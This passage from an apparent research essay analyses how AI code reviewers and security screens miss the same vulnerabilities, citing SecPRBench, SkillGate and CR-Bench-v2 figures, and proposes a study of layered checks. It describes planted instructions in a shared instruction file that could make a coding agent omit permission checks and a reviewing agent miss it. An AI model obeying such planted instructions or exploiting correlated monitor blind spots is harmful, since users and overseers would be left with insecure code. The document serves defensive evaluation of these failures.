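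On SecPRBench, several models reviewing together caught more vulnerabilities than one model alone, but they often missed the same ones. Grok 4.6 alone missed 58 vulnerabilities, and adding the other three of the top four models reduced that to 24. Adding the remaining four models caught only one more, leaving 23 that no model found. If the models' misses had been independent, the top four would together have missed about one vulnerability, and all eight about 0.05.

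The misses of two models from the same company overlapped especially closely. GPT-6 sol missed 63 vulnerabilities, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, found only four of them. If the two models' misses had been independent, GPT-5.6 sol would have found about 35.

Munir and colleagues' three screens overlap less in what they miss. If their misses were independent, the screens together would miss 15.5% of flawed programs, but they missed 21.6%. Out of 850 flawed programs, about 184 would get through instead of 132. Some of this overlap may be an artefact, because a sound program that the hand-written patterns wrongly flagged would count as a miss for all three screens.

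Some flaws are harder for every reviewer to find, so models can miss the same ones without sharing a blind spot. Changing the method can still help. Anthropic's harness completed 22 of the 23 tasks in which all eight models had missed the vulnerability, and it found six of those vulnerabilities. However, each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings, so the developer would have had a lot to read.

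How a team combines the layers also matters, because a second check lowers the miss rate only if it can block code or text that the first check passed. In SkillGate, the language model can only overrule the patterns' warnings. It reduced false alarms from 406 to about 17 but raised the number of missed malicious skills from 15 to about 35. That may be a sensible trade, but people usually expect an extra layer to reduce misses.

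Planted instructions could increase the overlap in the flaws that checks miss if the reviewing agent loads the same instruction file as the agent that wrote the code. Checks that rely on different evidence seem to be the best remedy. For example, an automated test that requests another customer's invoice doesn't use the instruction file. Layering checks helps, but multiplying their published miss rates would make a project look much safer than it is, because the misses overlap.

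To find out how much combining checks helps against planted instructions, researchers would need to run every check on the same set of code changes and record which flaws each one missed. The set should include changes that lack permission checks because of planted instructions, and matching harmless changes to measure false alarms. Human reviewers should see the same changes. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has part of this design. It uses 584 pull-request tasks to measure how often an AI reviewer finds a known defect and how many of its comments are useful, but the defects come from ordinary software issues rather than planted instructions.

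Such a study could be fairly small. If two checks each miss 30% of flawed changes, testing about 100 such changes would give an 80% chance of detecting that both miss 15% of them rather than 9%, at the usual 5% significance level. Some of the analysis needs no new experiment. Munir and colleagues have released their programs and scoring tools, and Yang and colleagues have released the SecPRBench reports and verdicts. Anyone could use these to calculate the overlap for each type of flaw, although neither set includes a case where a planted instruction removed a permission check.
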